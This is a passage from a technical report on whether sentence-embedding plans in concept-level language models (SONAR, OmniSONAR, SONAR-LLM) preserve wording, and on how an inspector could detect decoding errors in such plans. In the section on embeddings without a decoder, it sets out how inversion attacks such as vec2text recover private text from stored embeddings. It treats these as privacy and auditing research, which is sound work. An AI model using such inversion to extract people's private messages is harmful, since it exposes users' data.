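SONAR's BLEU hardly changes between 8 and 32 tokens, while the share of exact copies falls from about one in seven to one in 125. The test puts SONAR at a disadvantage because it was trained on whole sentences, and most of the windows start or end mid-sentence. Its decoder may complete or tidy a fragment, which prevents an exact match without losing any content. Still, BLEU can be around 70 when almost no window is reproduced word for word.

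The comparison with Li's own model supports the view that SONAR's training objective causes much of the loss. Li's model, trained only to copy its input exactly, reproduced nearly half the 16-token windows without error from a vector of the same size. But Li's vectors are much less organised by meaning, and SONAR beat them on all four similarity and search tasks he tried. SONAR also had the higher BLEU at 32, 64 and, narrowly, 128 tokens, so training for exact copying doesn't automatically help with longer text.

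Li's chunks vary in length. His program decodes backwards from a given point, finds where the decoder first goes wrong, and starts a new vector there. Easier passages therefore get longer chunks, and the average is between 6.5 and 12.2 tokens, depending on how many errors the operator allows. At the same average length, these chunks preserved more text than chunks with random boundaries. A vector plan could in principle use more vectors for sentences full of names and figures, but it would then lose one of the main attractions of the LCM, which is that one step covers a whole sentence.

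SONAR's BLEU falls to 17 at 128 tokens, roughly the length of a paragraph, so a single SONAR vector of a full paragraph would be close to unreadable. This may be one reason to plan a paragraph by encoding a short description of it, as the LCM team did.

### What the 2026 encoder changes

Janeiro and colleagues trained the newer Omnilingual SONAR, or OmniSONAR, partly on decoys, which are sentences that differ from the correct translation in some small detail. The encoder learned to place five decoys per source sentence away from the true translation. On the search test with altered names, numbers and causal relations, the error rate over 201 languages fell from 15.3% for the original SONAR to 6.1%. The test doesn't use a decoder, so the improvement comes from the encoder. The new vectors better separate sentences that differ only in a number, which is necessary for decoding the right one.

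In their trial runs, an objective that only pulled translations together and pushed other sentences apart gave an error rate of 16.2%. Adding a decoder that had to produce the translation from the single vector lowered it to 9.0%, and adding the decoys lowered it to 7.1%. This suggests that requiring the vector to be decodable made it more sensitive to details. A copying objective had the opposite effect in the original SONAR, but copying lets the encoder represent each language separately, and translation doesn't.

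OmniSONAR's main decoding results are scores for translation into English, so they can't be compared directly with AutoBLEU. On FLORES200, the 200-language version of Flores, OmniSONAR scored 55.4 on chrF++, a measure of overlap in short runs of characters, and the original SONAR scored 52.9. NLLB-3B, a translation model whose decoder can use every token vector of the source, scored 55.8. On a learned measure of translation quality, OmniSONAR scored 0.878 and NLLB-3B scored 0.849. Encoding a sentence as a single vector therefore now loses very little translation quality. However, a wrong digit usually lowers translation scores only slightly, for the same reason as with BLEU.

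Janeiro and colleagues split long English documents into sentences, encoded each one with OmniSONAR, and trained a network to reconstruct the full text from the sequence of vectors. It scored 99.71 on 100 how-to articles averaging 6,725 characters, compared with 88 for the best SONAR decoder. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new encoder, from training the network for this exact task, or from giving it all the document's sentences together, which could let it recover a name garbled in one vector from another.

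About 99.9% of individual words matched. An article of that length has perhaps 1,200 words, so on average about one word per article was wrong or out of place. Such an error is minor if it replaces "big" with "large" but serious if it changes the dose of a medicine. The vectors also came from real sentences, as in all the tests so far.

A vector for a longer text is less reliable. In another test, OmniSONAR had to match whole documents to their translations among altered copies with a sentence missing, replaced or out of order. Its average error rate was 1.7% without the altered copies and 7.7% with them (17.3% for Korean). Janeiro and colleagues think that training on single sentences biases such encoders towards the start of a document. A smaller version with some extra training on paragraphs reduced the average to 2.3%. If designers use one vector for a long passage, the end may therefore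 be the part most likely to be lost.

### SONAR-LLM: training through the decoder

SONAR-LLM, by Dragunov and colleagues, trains its predicted vectors through the frozen SONAR decoder. Written out, the loss is

L = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p(sₜ,ᵢ | x̂ₜ, sₜ,₁ … sₜ,ᵢ₋₁),

where x̂ₜ is the predicted vector for sentence t and sₜ,ᵢ is token i of that sentence. At each position the decoder receives the correct tokens up to that point. To generate text, the model needs one prediction per sentence, where a diffusion LCM needs some 40 cleaning steps. It stops when a predicted vector is nearly identical to the one for "End of sequence.", or after 32 sentences.

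The comparison on children's stories covered SONAR-LLM, two kinds of LCM and a token model, trained at five sizes with three runs of each. GPT-4o graded 512 stories from each. At the largest size, the token model got the best grades on every criterion, including coherence, and SONAR-LLM came second. The LCMs scored far below SONAR-LLM on everything except creativity, where the gap was smaller.

| | Grammar | Creativity | Plot |
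|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Regression LCM | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The models had the same depth and width, but SONAR-LLM had about 700 million trainable parameters and the token model 900 million, which might account for some of the gap. Both scored 39.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures the word overlap between a generated next sentence and the real one by their longest shared sequence of words.

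Summaries are more informative about wording. Dragunov and colleagues tested these with models of 1.3 billion parameters. On XSum, whose reference summaries rephrase the article, SONAR-LLM scored 18.5 and the token model 20.2. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries stay close to the original text, SONAR-LLM scored 15.5 and the token model 18.4. METEOR, another overlap measure, had a much wider gap on the second set, at 10.0 against 16.9. This is roughly what one would expect of a model that receives the article as SONAR vectors, which record its wording only approximately.

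They also calculated that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token model once the text exceeds about 4,096 tokens, assuming sentences average 60 tokens. At the average token length in the LCM's training data, 60 tokens is almost 200 characters, which is about the segmenter's limit and close to the length at which Li found no exact copies. Encoding longer sentences as vectors saves more computation but loses more of the wording.

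#### The price of a private decoder

Because SONAR-LLM keeps the SONAR decoder frozen, anyone inspecting a predicted vector can download the decoder, run it on the vector and get the same sentence that the model would output.

When Dragunov and colleagues trained the decoder along with the rest of the model, the loss on held-out text fell by more than 10% and accuracy on the number-finding test nearly doubled, which is a real improvement for plans full of figures. But joint training can change both the vectors and how the decoder reads them. The loss is low for any vector and decoder that together produce the right words, and nothing in it keeps the predicted vectors in a form that the public decoder can decode correctly. Someone using the public decoder might get a slightly different sentence or a wholly different one. The team did not report decoding the new model's vectors with the original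 decoder, so the size of this drift is unknown.

Decoders can differ a good deal in what they recover from the same vectors, and fine detail depends most on having the right decoder. The LCM team's two decoders were up to 15 AutoBLEU points apart on identical vectors. Li gave his vectors to separately trained "reader" networks, which recovered the topic reliably but struggled with exact details. Sastre and Rosá got a language model to reproduce passages of over 200 tokens from a single vector, but they fitted each vector to the particular model that decoded it.

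The practical solution is to keep the model's own decoder with the model and give it to whoever has to inspect the plans. An outside auditor then relies on a component that the developer trained, but can compare its output with the public decoder's output on the same vectors. Disagreement on names and numbers would suggest that the public decoder no longer decodes the plans properly.

### Embeddings that come without a decoder

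Most sentence embeddings are made for search, and their makers never trained a decoder for them, but privacy research has shown that other people can often build one. A company might store only the embeddings of its customers' messages and assume that nobody could turn them back into text. An attacker's success in recovering the messages measures how much text someone else can get out of a vector, which is also what an inspector of vector plans wants to know.

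An early method from 2023, GEIA, puts the embedding in place of the first input token of a GPT-2-style network and trains the network to write out the original sentence. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, added a correction loop. Their system, vec2text, works in four steps:

1. A first network, the inverter, turns the embedding into a guess at the text.
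2. The program runs the guess through the original encoder and compares the result with the target embedding.
3. A second network, the corrector, takes both embeddings, their difference and the guessed text, and writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for a set number of rounds or until the guess stops getting closer.

In its strongest setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Most of that accuracy comes from correcting the text repeatedly. After a single correction, one set of results in the original paper had no exact matches and another had 5.2%. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and got similar overlap scores after one correction, 49.4 compared with 50.7 in the original and 40.8 compared with 44.1.

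Length also affects vec2text, which reached a BLEU of 95.5 on questions of about 15 tokens, 80.7 at about 24 tokens, 59.6 at 72 tokens and 14.5 on news texts of 128 tokens. Part of this decline is due to subject matter, since the 72-token texts came from the corpus on which the system trained, and another collection of almost the same length scored 44.9. The score on short questions is higher than any of SONAR's scores in Li's test, though the comparison is loose because the texts differ. Evidently, an embedding not designed to be decoded can hold most of the wording of a short sentence.

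In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to embeddings from OpenAI and Mistral, and compared them with GTR-base, an older open model. They used 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections. The text recovered from the OpenAI embedding matched the original exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, for 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones. The match rates were 31.6% and 18.5% for the Mistral embedding, and 14.8% and 11.1% for GTR-base. Short pieces of code were the hardest category for all three.

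BERTScore was above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose and every embedding, including GTR-base, where only about one general instruction in nine came back exactly. A text can therefore score high for meaning even when many of its words have changed. Some of those words may be names and numbers, which Elaasar and Lopes did not count separately. They also ran the training only once per embedding, so the ranking might not hold with other runs or other methods. The health-related texts may have done well because many of them use stock phrases, such as questions about the symptoms of a disease, which a decoder can fill in with little information from the vector.

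Building such a reader takes modest compute. Training took between 32 and 62 hours on five graphics cards for each encoder, using 8.8 million web passages. The trainer also needs access to the encoder, to embed millions of known texts and then each new guess.

The correction loop is attractive for vector plans because each guess can be checked by re-encoding it and measuring its distance from the target. If the distance is small, the guess probably accounts for most of the vector, but a sentence with one wrong digit can also be close. If no sentence matches a predicted plan vector exactly, some distance remains when the loop ends, which could be prediction error or content that the guess has missed.

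*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) reconstructs text from embeddings to which someone has deliberately added noise for protection. Its pipeline first learns to remove the noise, then trains an inverter on the cleaned vectors, tunes both parts together and finally trains a corrector. A predicted plan is also a true vector plus some error, so this kind of inverter might suit it better than plain vec2text, though prediction errors needn't resemble random noise. *ctELM* (2026) trains a language model to decode and manipulate embeddings of clinical trials, where the details a decoder tends to blur, such as doses and numbers of patients, matter most to a reader.

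### What a written plan leaves out

A written plan doesn't need a reconstruction test, because the program stores the words as tokens and gets the same words back, so AutoBLEU is always 100. Written plans lose content earlier, when the model decides what to put in the outline.

To measure that loss, evaluators have to compare the plan with the finished text. They can list the names, dates, amounts and events in the text and count how many of them the plan stated:

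coverage = details stated in the plan ÷ details in the finished text

A low reconstruction score is not a fault in itself. An outline is useful because it leaves things out. Barrault and colleagues describe a researcher who prepares a talk as a sequence of ideas and finds different words each time. The omissions are a problem for an inspector if they include something the inspector wanted to check.

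Llama wrote one-sentence plans for the LCM team from paragraphs that averaged about 127 tokens. A plan of average sentence length would be about a fifth as long, and the instruction to be brief makes the plans shorter still. The Superman plan keeps Voltar, the old enmity and the challenge, but drops the ruined neighbourhood and the fact that Superman had barely defeated Voltar the last time. Reference summaries in news datasets are even shorter relative to their sources. In the CNN and Daily Mail test set, the median article has 892 tokens and the median summary 78, or about 9%. These ratios only measure length, and a short plan can still have high coverage of names and figures if it contains little else.

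The sentence about Ilse Brandt shows how each form of plan treats the same facts.

| Plan | Date | Amount | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence: "On 14 March 2019 Ilse Brandt bought the old mill by the river for 4,250 euros." | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Outline heading: "Brandt buys the mill" | Missing | Missing | Surname only |
| Entity list: "Ilse Brandt; 14 March 2019; 4,250 euros; old mill" | Exact | Exact | Exact, but she could be the buyer or the seller |
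| SONAR vector of the full sentence | Probably present, may change in decoding | Probably present, may change in decoding | Probably present, may change in decoding |

The heading covers at most one detail in three, and any reader can see that it gives no date or price. If the model then writes that Brandt paid 6,000 euros in the spring of 2018, the text is consistent with the plan, but the person who approved the plan never approved that date or price. To prevent this, they would have to ask for a more detailed outline.

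The decoder for a sentence vector is a language model that produces complete, fluent sentences, so a detail lost in encoding or decoding is likely to be replaced by a different one rather than left out. A reader who sees "for 4,750 euros" has no reason to suspect an error, and if the vector was predicted, there is no source sentence to check the amount against.

A plan concept can suffer from both problems. Llama's one-sentence description leaves out most of the paragraph's details, and after the encoder turns that description into a vector, the decoder may change some of the details that remain. In a heading such as "Brandt buys the mill", the surname is the main detail the decoder could get wrong, but that error would make the whole paragraph about the wrong person.

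## Noise and prediction tests: when a plan decodes into the wrong sentence

Reconstruction tests use vectors encoded from real sentences, but an LCM predicts its plan vectors. A predicted vector can be close to the vector of a wrong sentence, or match no sentence. The decoder normally returns a sentence in either case.

Researchers study wrong decodings in two ways. Some add random noise to the vectors of real sentences and decode the result. This lets them control the size of the error, but a model's prediction errors may not resemble random noise. Others measure how far a model's predictions are from the true next sentence. This captures real prediction errors, but it also counts other good continuations as errors.

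### Fragility

Barrault and colleagues call an embedding fragile if a small change to it can destroy much of the meaning of the decoded text. They measure the fragility of a text w in four steps:

1. Encode w as a vector x and normalize it, which means subtracting a typical value (the median) from each of the 1,024 numbers and dividing by that number's usual spread.
2. Mix the normalized vector with Gaussian noise ε, where α is the variance of the noise in the mixture: √(1−α) · normalize(x) + √α · ε.
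3. Undo the normalization and decode the result into a new text, w′.
4. Score how similar w′ is to w.

Fragility is the average score with its sign reversed, so that a higher value means a more fragile text:

fragility(w) = −E[score(w, w′)]

Fragility is an average over random noise and all values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1 the original vector has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32. At α = 0.5 both have a weight of 0.71, and at α = 0.9 the noise dominates. The average therefore counts nearly destroyed vectors as much as slightly disturbed ones. A reasonably good model's predictions are probably more like the slightly disturbed ones, so fragility is better for ranking texts than for estimating how often a plan will decode wrongly.

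The team measured similarity with AutoBLEU and with the cosine similarity between embeddings of w and w′ from mGTE, a text encoder unrelated to SONAR. Cosine similarity is less sensitive to paraphrase than AutoBLEU.

They applied this to 50 million random text fragments, decoding each at nine noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9. AutoBLEU fell faster than cosine similarity as the noise increased, so exact wording was lost before general meaning. Both scores fell markedly more slowly with a decoder the team had retrained on noisy vectors than with the original, so fragility, like reconstruction accuracy, depends partly on the decoder.

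Scores also varied widely between fragments, partly because of their length. Long fragments lost similarity faster under noise, and the team concluded that sentences of more than 250 characters could be extremely challenging for SONAR and the LCM. Splitting them does not always help, because a badly placed cut can produce short pieces that are more fragile than the whole. Short but complex technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of similar length.

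The most fragile 5% were typically links, references, unique identifiers, numerical entries and text that switches between languages. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR was not trained on such material or that its tokenizer fails on it. They also warn that the factual accuracy of fragile generated sentences "may easily be compromised". This is a problem for anyone checking a plan, since references, identifiers and numbers are often what they most want to check. The result is for the 2023 encoder. The 2026 encoder may do better because its training data includes code and mathematics.

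The team also trained a diffusion LCM in which fragile sentences counted for less. Measuring fragility takes a lot of compute, so they trained a small network on 50 million sentences to estimate it from the vector. With the weighting, the LCM's accuracy at placing its prediction nearer to the true next sentence than to other sentences rose from 75.4% to 76.5% on web pages and from 78.8% to 80.7% on Wikipedia. But such a model learns less from sentences with references and figures, which could make its plans less reliable on those details. The team didn't use the weighting for its 7-billion-parameter model.

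An inspector could use both tools on a predicted plan. The small network could flag a vector that belongs to a fragile kind of sentence. Adding a little noise to the vector and decoding it twenty times would show which details change. If the price comes out as 4,250 euros eleven times and as something else nine times, the reader shouldn't rely on it. If it is the same all twenty times, it is stable but could still be wrong.

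### Distance before and after decoding

To test predictions, Barrault and colleagues gave each model the true vectors of a document up to some point and had it predict the next one. They then computed two distances from the true next vector xₙ:

- **Distance**, ‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖², applies to the predicted vector itself.
- **Round-trip distance**, ‖E(D(x̂ₙ)) − xₙ‖², applies to the vector obtained by decoding the prediction into a sentence and encoding that sentence again.

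The paper calls both of them Euclidean distances, although its formulas square them. Either way, a smaller number means a closer match. The table compares the regression model with the "two-tower" diffusion model, in which one network processes the preceding sentences and another turns noise into the next vector. Both models have about 1.6 billion parameters.

| Corpus | Regression: distance | Regression: round-trip | Two-tower diffusion: distance | Two-tower diffusion: round-trip |
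|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| Web pages | 0.204 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Wikipedia | 0.229 | 0.283 | 0.307 | 0.297 |
| Books | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

Before decoding, the regression model's prediction is clearly closer to the true vector than the diffusion model's on every corpus. Decoding increases the regression model's distance by 24% to 34%, so it is no longer closer, while the diffusion model's distance hardly changes. This fits Barrault and colleagues' expectation that the decoder moves an implausible vector to the nearest plausible one.

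The table also gives a minimum length for r, the part of a predicted vector that its decoded sentence doesn't account for. If decoding and re-encoding a vector changes its distance from the true sentence's embedding by some amount, the vector must have moved at least that far. For the regression model on short stories, r must therefore have an average length of at least about 0.06, whether or not the published figures are squared. For the diffusion model the minimum is close to zero, but r could be much larger, because a vector can move a long way and end up as far from the true sentence as before.

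Decoding can also bring a vector nearer to the truth. Another of the team's diffusion models, trained with a wider range of noise levels, had a distance from the true vectors on web pages of 0.307 before decoding and 0.265 after. Its raw vectors were further from the true ones than the standard diffusion model's, but its decoded sentences were almost as close as that model's, so the decoder seems to have removed some of the error. This improves the finished text, but it also means that the sentence an inspector reads can differ a good deal from the vector the model passes to its next step.

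Both measures require the true next sentence, which doesn't exist when a model is writing something new. An inspector can still compute ‖E(D(x̂)) − x̂‖, the distance between the predicted vector and the embedding of the sentence it decodes to. The LCM paper doesn't report this distance, though it would be the most useful of the three measures for judging how well a decoded plan represents its vector.

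### Averaging between plausible sentences

The regression model's low distance comes from predicting averages. Suppose Superman has just recognised Voltar's work in the ruined neighbourhood, and that two continuations are equally likely:

- **A:** "He set off at once to find Voltar."
- **B:** "He stayed to search the rubble for survivors."

If the vectors of sentences A and B differ in only one number, +1 for A and −1 for B, a model can predict the midpoint every time or pick one of the two sentences at random.

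| Prediction | Squared distance if it picks correctly | Squared distance if it picks wrongly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, the midpoint | 1 (no pick) | 1 (no pick) | 1 |
| +1 or −1 at random | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Training on squared distance favours the midpoint between the two continuations because its average squared error is half that of either one, although neither sentence's embedding is there. The decoder might then blend the two ("He searched the rubble for Voltar"), choose one, or produce a vague sentence such as "He went to help". A reader could not tell from the decoded text that the plan averaged two incompatible continuations.

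In general, squared error is lowest at the mean of the possible outcomes, and a model that samples perfectly from those outcomes has exactly twice the squared error of a model that predicts their mean. So the diffusion model's larger distance is not evidence that it is worse.

Two other measurements support the averaging explanation. The first is contrastive accuracy, the share of other sentences in a batch that are further from the prediction than the true next sentence is. On short stories it was 72.4% for regression and 80.6% for two-tower diffusion. The second is how much the ten preceding sentences raise the probability GPT-2 gives the decoded sentence, averaged per token. The diffusion model scored 1.137 on short stories and 1.134 on web pages, while the regression model scored 0.062 and −0.105. The preceding text thus gave GPT-2 almost no help in predicting the sentences decoded from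 the regression model's vectors.

The diffusion models had a different weakness. Their predictions were about twice as similar to an earlier sentence in the document as the true next sentence was (2.09 times on short stories and 2.27 times on web pages for the two-tower model). The decoded plan may therefore restate what the text has already said.

Shao and colleagues avoid averaging with a different training objective, the energy score:

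S = E‖x′ − x″‖ − 2 · E‖x − y‖

Here x, x′ and x″ are separate samples from the model, y is the true vector, and a higher score is better. The first term rewards variety among the samples and the second rewards closeness to the true vector. In the Superman example, the midpoint model always gives the same answer, so its first term is 0 and its score is 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. For the model that picks at random, two samples differ by 2 half the time, so the first term is 1 and the score is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. The objective now favours the model that produces a real sentence. It also lets the network produce a vector in one step, whereas diffusion takes dozens.

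A model that samples one possible sentence instead of averaging several is more likely to produce a plan vector that matches a sentence, but that sentence may be the wrong one. If sentence B was right for the story and the model sampled sentence A, the vector decodes cleanly into A. A reader can find this planning error by reading the decoded sentence, as with a written plan.

### What a small vector error does and does not guarantee

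Hong (2026) proves in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that a low distance between the predicted and actual vectors does not guarantee that the decoded words will be right unless further conditions hold. His extreme case is an encoder that turns every text into the same vector. The prediction error is then zero, but the vector carries no information about the next word. An LCM avoids this case because its SONAR encoder is frozen. However, the vectors of two sentences that differ in one digit can still be very close together, so a prediction can be almost perfect by distance and give the wrong digit.

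Hong also separates the error of one prediction from the error that builds up when a model takes its own predictions as input. The LCM table covers only one-prediction error, because the models received the true preceding vectors. In Hong's simplest example, each new value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random variation. The best possible predictor has a squared error of 1 after one step, 4.29 after 8 steps on its own output, and 5.08 after 16. If the factor is 1, the error grows by 1 at every step without limit.

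Some of this growth is harmless in text, because a story can depart from the original document without getting worse. Errors in parts of a vector that have no effect on the output are more worrying. Hong shows that a model can predict the next token perfectly while such a part drifts further off at every step. His theorems are about the internal states of token models, but an LCM that feeds its vectors back without re-encoding them has the same structure. Its decoded sentences could all look right while the rest of the vector drifts, until the drift begins to affect a later sentence.

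### Why the decoded sentence can hide the error

The SONAR decoder produces each token from the plan vector and the tokens it has already produced. The vector determines the choice when its signal is clear, but when the signal is weak or contradictory, the decoder relies more on which words usually follow each other and can produce an ordinary, grammatical sentence that the vector barely supports.

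Speech recognition has the same problem. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) describes how recognizers given distorted or echoing audio sometimes output a coherent sentence that the speaker never said. According to the paper, a recognizer fabricates a fluent sentence only when it has lost track of the audio, but losing track doesn't always lead to fabrication. Sometimes the output is nonsense, which is easier to spot.

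Large errors often show in the text of LCMs too. When the task was to expand a short summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article into a longer text, a classifier gave the LCM's sentences an average acceptability of 0.47, against 0.84 to 0.96 for three token models. On XSum the LCM scored 0.60, below two of the token models but far above the third, Gemma, whose text was extremely repetitive. In the children's-story comparison by Dragunov and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the regression LCM only 1.3 for coherence. Barrault and colleagues say that even small modelling errors could give predictions that can't be decoded into a correct sentence.

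Errors are dangerous when they are too small to break the grammar but large enough to change a fact. Numbers are the worst case because they are among the most fragile content in SONAR, and a wrong price looks as normal as the right one. A more robust decoder makes such errors rarer, but it also produces clean text from worse vectors, so the remaining errors may be harder to notice.

Written plans can hide errors too, and a fair comparison has to separate damage to the plan from a mistake in it.

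| What happened | What the reader has | Can the reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault scrambled characters in a written plan | "Ilse Brqndt buoght the old mill for 4,250 euros" | Yes, immediately |
| The model wrote the wrong price in a written plan | "Ilse Brandt bought the old mill for 4,750 euros" | Only by checking the price against a source |
| Prediction error changed the price when the decoder read a vector plan | "Ilse Brandt bought the old mill for 4,750 euros" | Only by checking the price against a source |

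The last two rows look the same to the reader, but the model receives different inputs. With the written plan, the model's input contains 4,750, and correcting the figure changes that input. With the vector plan, the model receives a vector that may be closer to 4,250, or to no particular price, so a reader who reports that the model planned to write 4,750 may be mistaken.

### Detecting bad vectors by repeated encoding and decoding

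Software might catch decoding errors that people can't, but the established method in translation needs a source text, and a predicted plan has none. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (2024) describes BLASER-QE, which encodes the source text and its translation with SONAR and scores how well the two vectors match. At the time, it was the top performer on HalOmi, a benchmark of hallucinated translations. For a predicted plan, a program can only compare the decoded sentence with the vector it came from.

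Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, built a detector for decoding failures in SONAR. They found that certain dimensions of the embedding (individual numbers in it) are sensitive to perturbations and can indicate that decoding has gone wrong. Their detector, which they describe as accurate, uses the consistency between successive rounds of encoding and decoding. They also explored correcting anomalies by changing specific dimensions, but do not present this as a finished repair method.

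A check based on this kind of consistency can work as follows:

1. Decode the plan vector x̂ into a sentence s₁.
2. Encode s₁ as a new vector x₁.
3. Decode x₁ into a second sentence s₂.
4. Raise an alarm if x₁ is far from x̂, or if s₂ differs from s₁.

A vector that matches a real sentence should be almost unchanged after it is decoded and re-encoded. A vector halfway between "He set off at once to find Voltar" and "He stayed to search the rubble for survivors" should move towards one of them, and that movement indicates that the original vector matched neither. The check needs no source text or training data from the model under inspection, so an outside auditor can run it with the public encoder and decoder.

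Decoding a plan, re-encoding the sentence and decoding it again cannot establish that the plan is right. If the model predicts the exact vector of "Ilse Brandt bought the old mill for 4,750 euros", every round returns the same sentence, whatever the true price was. The test can also miss some decoding errors. Suppose the vector represents the surname "Brandl", but the decoder turns it into the more common "Brandt". The encoder then produces the vector of the sentence with "Brandt", which lies close to the original, and the decoder returns "Brandt" again. The two sentences match, so the mistake shows up only in the small distance between the vectors. An operator who sets the alarm threshold low enough to catch it will probably get many false alarms from harmless rewording.

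Allesiardo and colleagues' detector covers anomalies in SONAR embeddings generally. An LCM may make different kinds of errors, so a developer would have to measure the detector's misses and false alarms again on predicted vectors. Changing a few numbers so that a vector decodes cleanly may recover the intended sentence, or it may only produce a different fluent one. Unless the model then uses the corrected vector, the inspector is reading a repaired copy rather than the model's actual plan.

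Other work also suggests that single numbers in a SONAR vector can be informative. *SPARTA* (2025) compared each dimension with sentence length in 790 texts and found a correlation of −0.956 for dimension 654. The average absolute correlation across 100 randomly chosen dimensions was 0.20. The paper gives the embedding 768 dimensions, while the standard SONAR encoder has 1,024, so the index may not carry over. A program could use such a dimension as a rough checksum by comparing the length it implies with the length of the decoded sentence. If a plan vector implies thirty tokens but decodes into eight, the sentence has probably lost a clause. The check would not detect a wrong name of the same length.

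*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) scores whether the step from one sentence vector to the next fits the steps found in a body of text. This score could flag a plan that jumps to an unrelated subject, but it would probably miss a wrong figure in a plausible next sentence. The paper tests stability by adding noise with a length of about 0.03 to the step between two sentences about the costs of a regulation. Even the smallest distance in the LCM table is more than five times that, so we can learn little about predicted plans from this test. The comparison is rough because part of an LCM's distance reflects acceptable alternative sentences.

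### Probes for correctness

A probe detects a property such as grammaticality directly from the vector, without using the decoder. In one small project, two researchers with about four days each used probes to test whether SONAR vectors contain information about the correctness of the input. They encoded correct and incorrect examples from several domains and trained a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each vector, to tell them apart.

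| Property | Correct and incorrect examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Python code that runs | Short functions that print a greeting, and similar ones with faults such as division by zero | 96% |
| Grammaticality | Sentences, and the same sentences with the words in jumbled order | 93% |
| Addition | "The result of X + Y is Z", with Z either right or a random number | 76% |
| Subtraction and multiplication | The same pattern | Below chance |
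| Legal chess games | Random games in standard notation, some with illegal moves | Weak, and better with more illegal moves |
| The position on the chess board | Whether White still has a queen, which side has more pieces, and similar facts | No better than always giving the commonest answer |

The grammar probe that the researchers trained on English also worked in other languages, which suits a plan vector that can be decoded into any of them. Their explanation for the ranking is that valid text follows regular patterns, which are easier to compress and reconstruct, so the encoder learns them as a by-product. If so, a probe detects whether text has a familiar, regular form but gives little information about whether a statement is true. The sharp drop from code to chess positions fits this explanation.

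The high scores also came from easy contrasts. Jumbling a sentence's words damages it far more than a language model's typical mistakes do, and a program that fails by dividing by zero contains an expression that reveals the error. In the addition test, the wrong answers were random numbers, many presumably far from the right one. The probe was still wrong about one time in four, and a one-digit error would be harder to detect.

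When few plans contain errors, even an accurate probe can raise many false alarms. Suppose that one plan in twenty is ungrammatical, and that the grammar probe is right 93% of the time on both good and bad sentences. Among 1,000 plans, it would correctly flag about 47 of the 50 bad ones and wrongly flag about 67 of the 950 good ones, so more than half the alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second decoding, but not if a person has to look into every one.

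The probes were also trained on vectors the encoder produced from actual text, some of it deliberately wrong. A predicted vector that lies between two sentences is a different kind of fault, and a probe might classify it either way. To find out how probes handle such vectors, researchers would have to train and test them on an LCM's predictions, with people judging the decoded sentences.

The table below applies two of these checks to four possible faults in a plan for the sentence about Ilse Brandt and the mill. The entries are expected outcomes based on how the checks work, not test results.

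| Fault | Repeated encoding and decoding | Grammar probe |
|---|---|---|
| The vector lies between two different sentences | Probably an alarm | Unclear |
| The vector represents the words in jumbled order | Probably an alarm, if the decoder tidies the order | Alarm |
| The vector represents 4,250 euros, but the decoder outputs 4,750 | Small change in the vector, easy to miss | No alarm |
| The vector represents 4,750 euros, and the true price was 4,250 | No alarm | No alarm |

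If the sales contract is available, searching the decoded plan for the price would catch the faults in the last two rows. The same search works on a written plan. In the third row, however, the search would flag an error that isn't in the model's own plan, and correcting the decoded text might not change the vector.

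## Editing tests: whether a change to the plan does what was intended

An editor can correct a wrong name in a written plan by retyping it, which is a text edit. There are two ways to edit a vector plan. In a direction edit, the editor adds a second vector that moves the plan towards the new content. In a re-encoding edit, the editor decodes the plan, changes the sentence and encodes it again.

A test should check whether the requested change appeared, whether anything else changed, and whether the editor could have predicted the result. Testers need unedited runs for comparison, because a model that samples its words writes a different text each time from the same plan.

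None of the vector tests below runs an edited sentence embedding through an LCM. The SONAR experiments decode the edited vector immediately, so they test whether that one sentence changed, not whether later sentences changed to match. In the experiments where a model continues writing after the edit, researchers edited a hidden state inside a token model, not a sentence embedding.

### Adding a direction to the vector

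One of the two researchers behind the four-day probing project also tried arithmetic on SONAR vectors. The aim was to turn "dog a bit dog b" into "dog a bit cat b" without touching the text. The researcher encoded two strings made mostly of a filler token (shown here as a dot), subtracted one vector from the other, and added the difference to the vector x of the full string:

x′ = x + E("· · · cat ·") − E("· · · dog ·")

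The decoder returned "cat a bit cat b". In further trials, this vector turned every "dog" into "cat". A second difference vector, from strings that also had "dog" as the first word, changed only the fourth word.

| Difference vector added | Starting text | Intended result | Decoded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "· · · cat ·" minus "· · · dog ·" | dog a bit dog b | dog a bit cat b | cat a bit cat b |
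| "dog · · cat ·" minus "dog · · dog ·" | dog is happy dog now | dog is happy cat now | As intended |
| "· · dog · · ·" minus "· dog · · · ·" | · cat · · · · | · · cat · · · | As intended |
| Difference between "· · apple · ·" and "· · bit · ·" | dog a bit dog b | dog a apple dog b | dog a likes dog b |

If a SONAR vector were a sum of one contribution per word, the first two difference vectors would be identical, since the extra "dog" in first place cancels out. They had different effects, so the encoder mixes each word with the words around it. An editor therefore can't look up a "Voltar to Luthor" vector and rely on it in every sentence. Similarly, the vector that moved a word one place to the right worked only when the filler token stayed the same.

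When the researcher tried to replace a verb with a noun, the decoder returned a different verb, which suggests that it favours valid English over the exact edit. But by the researcher's description, the edit subtracted "apple" from "bit", which would push the vector away from "apple". Unless that is just a slip in the description, the result is little evidence of how the decoder handles grammar.

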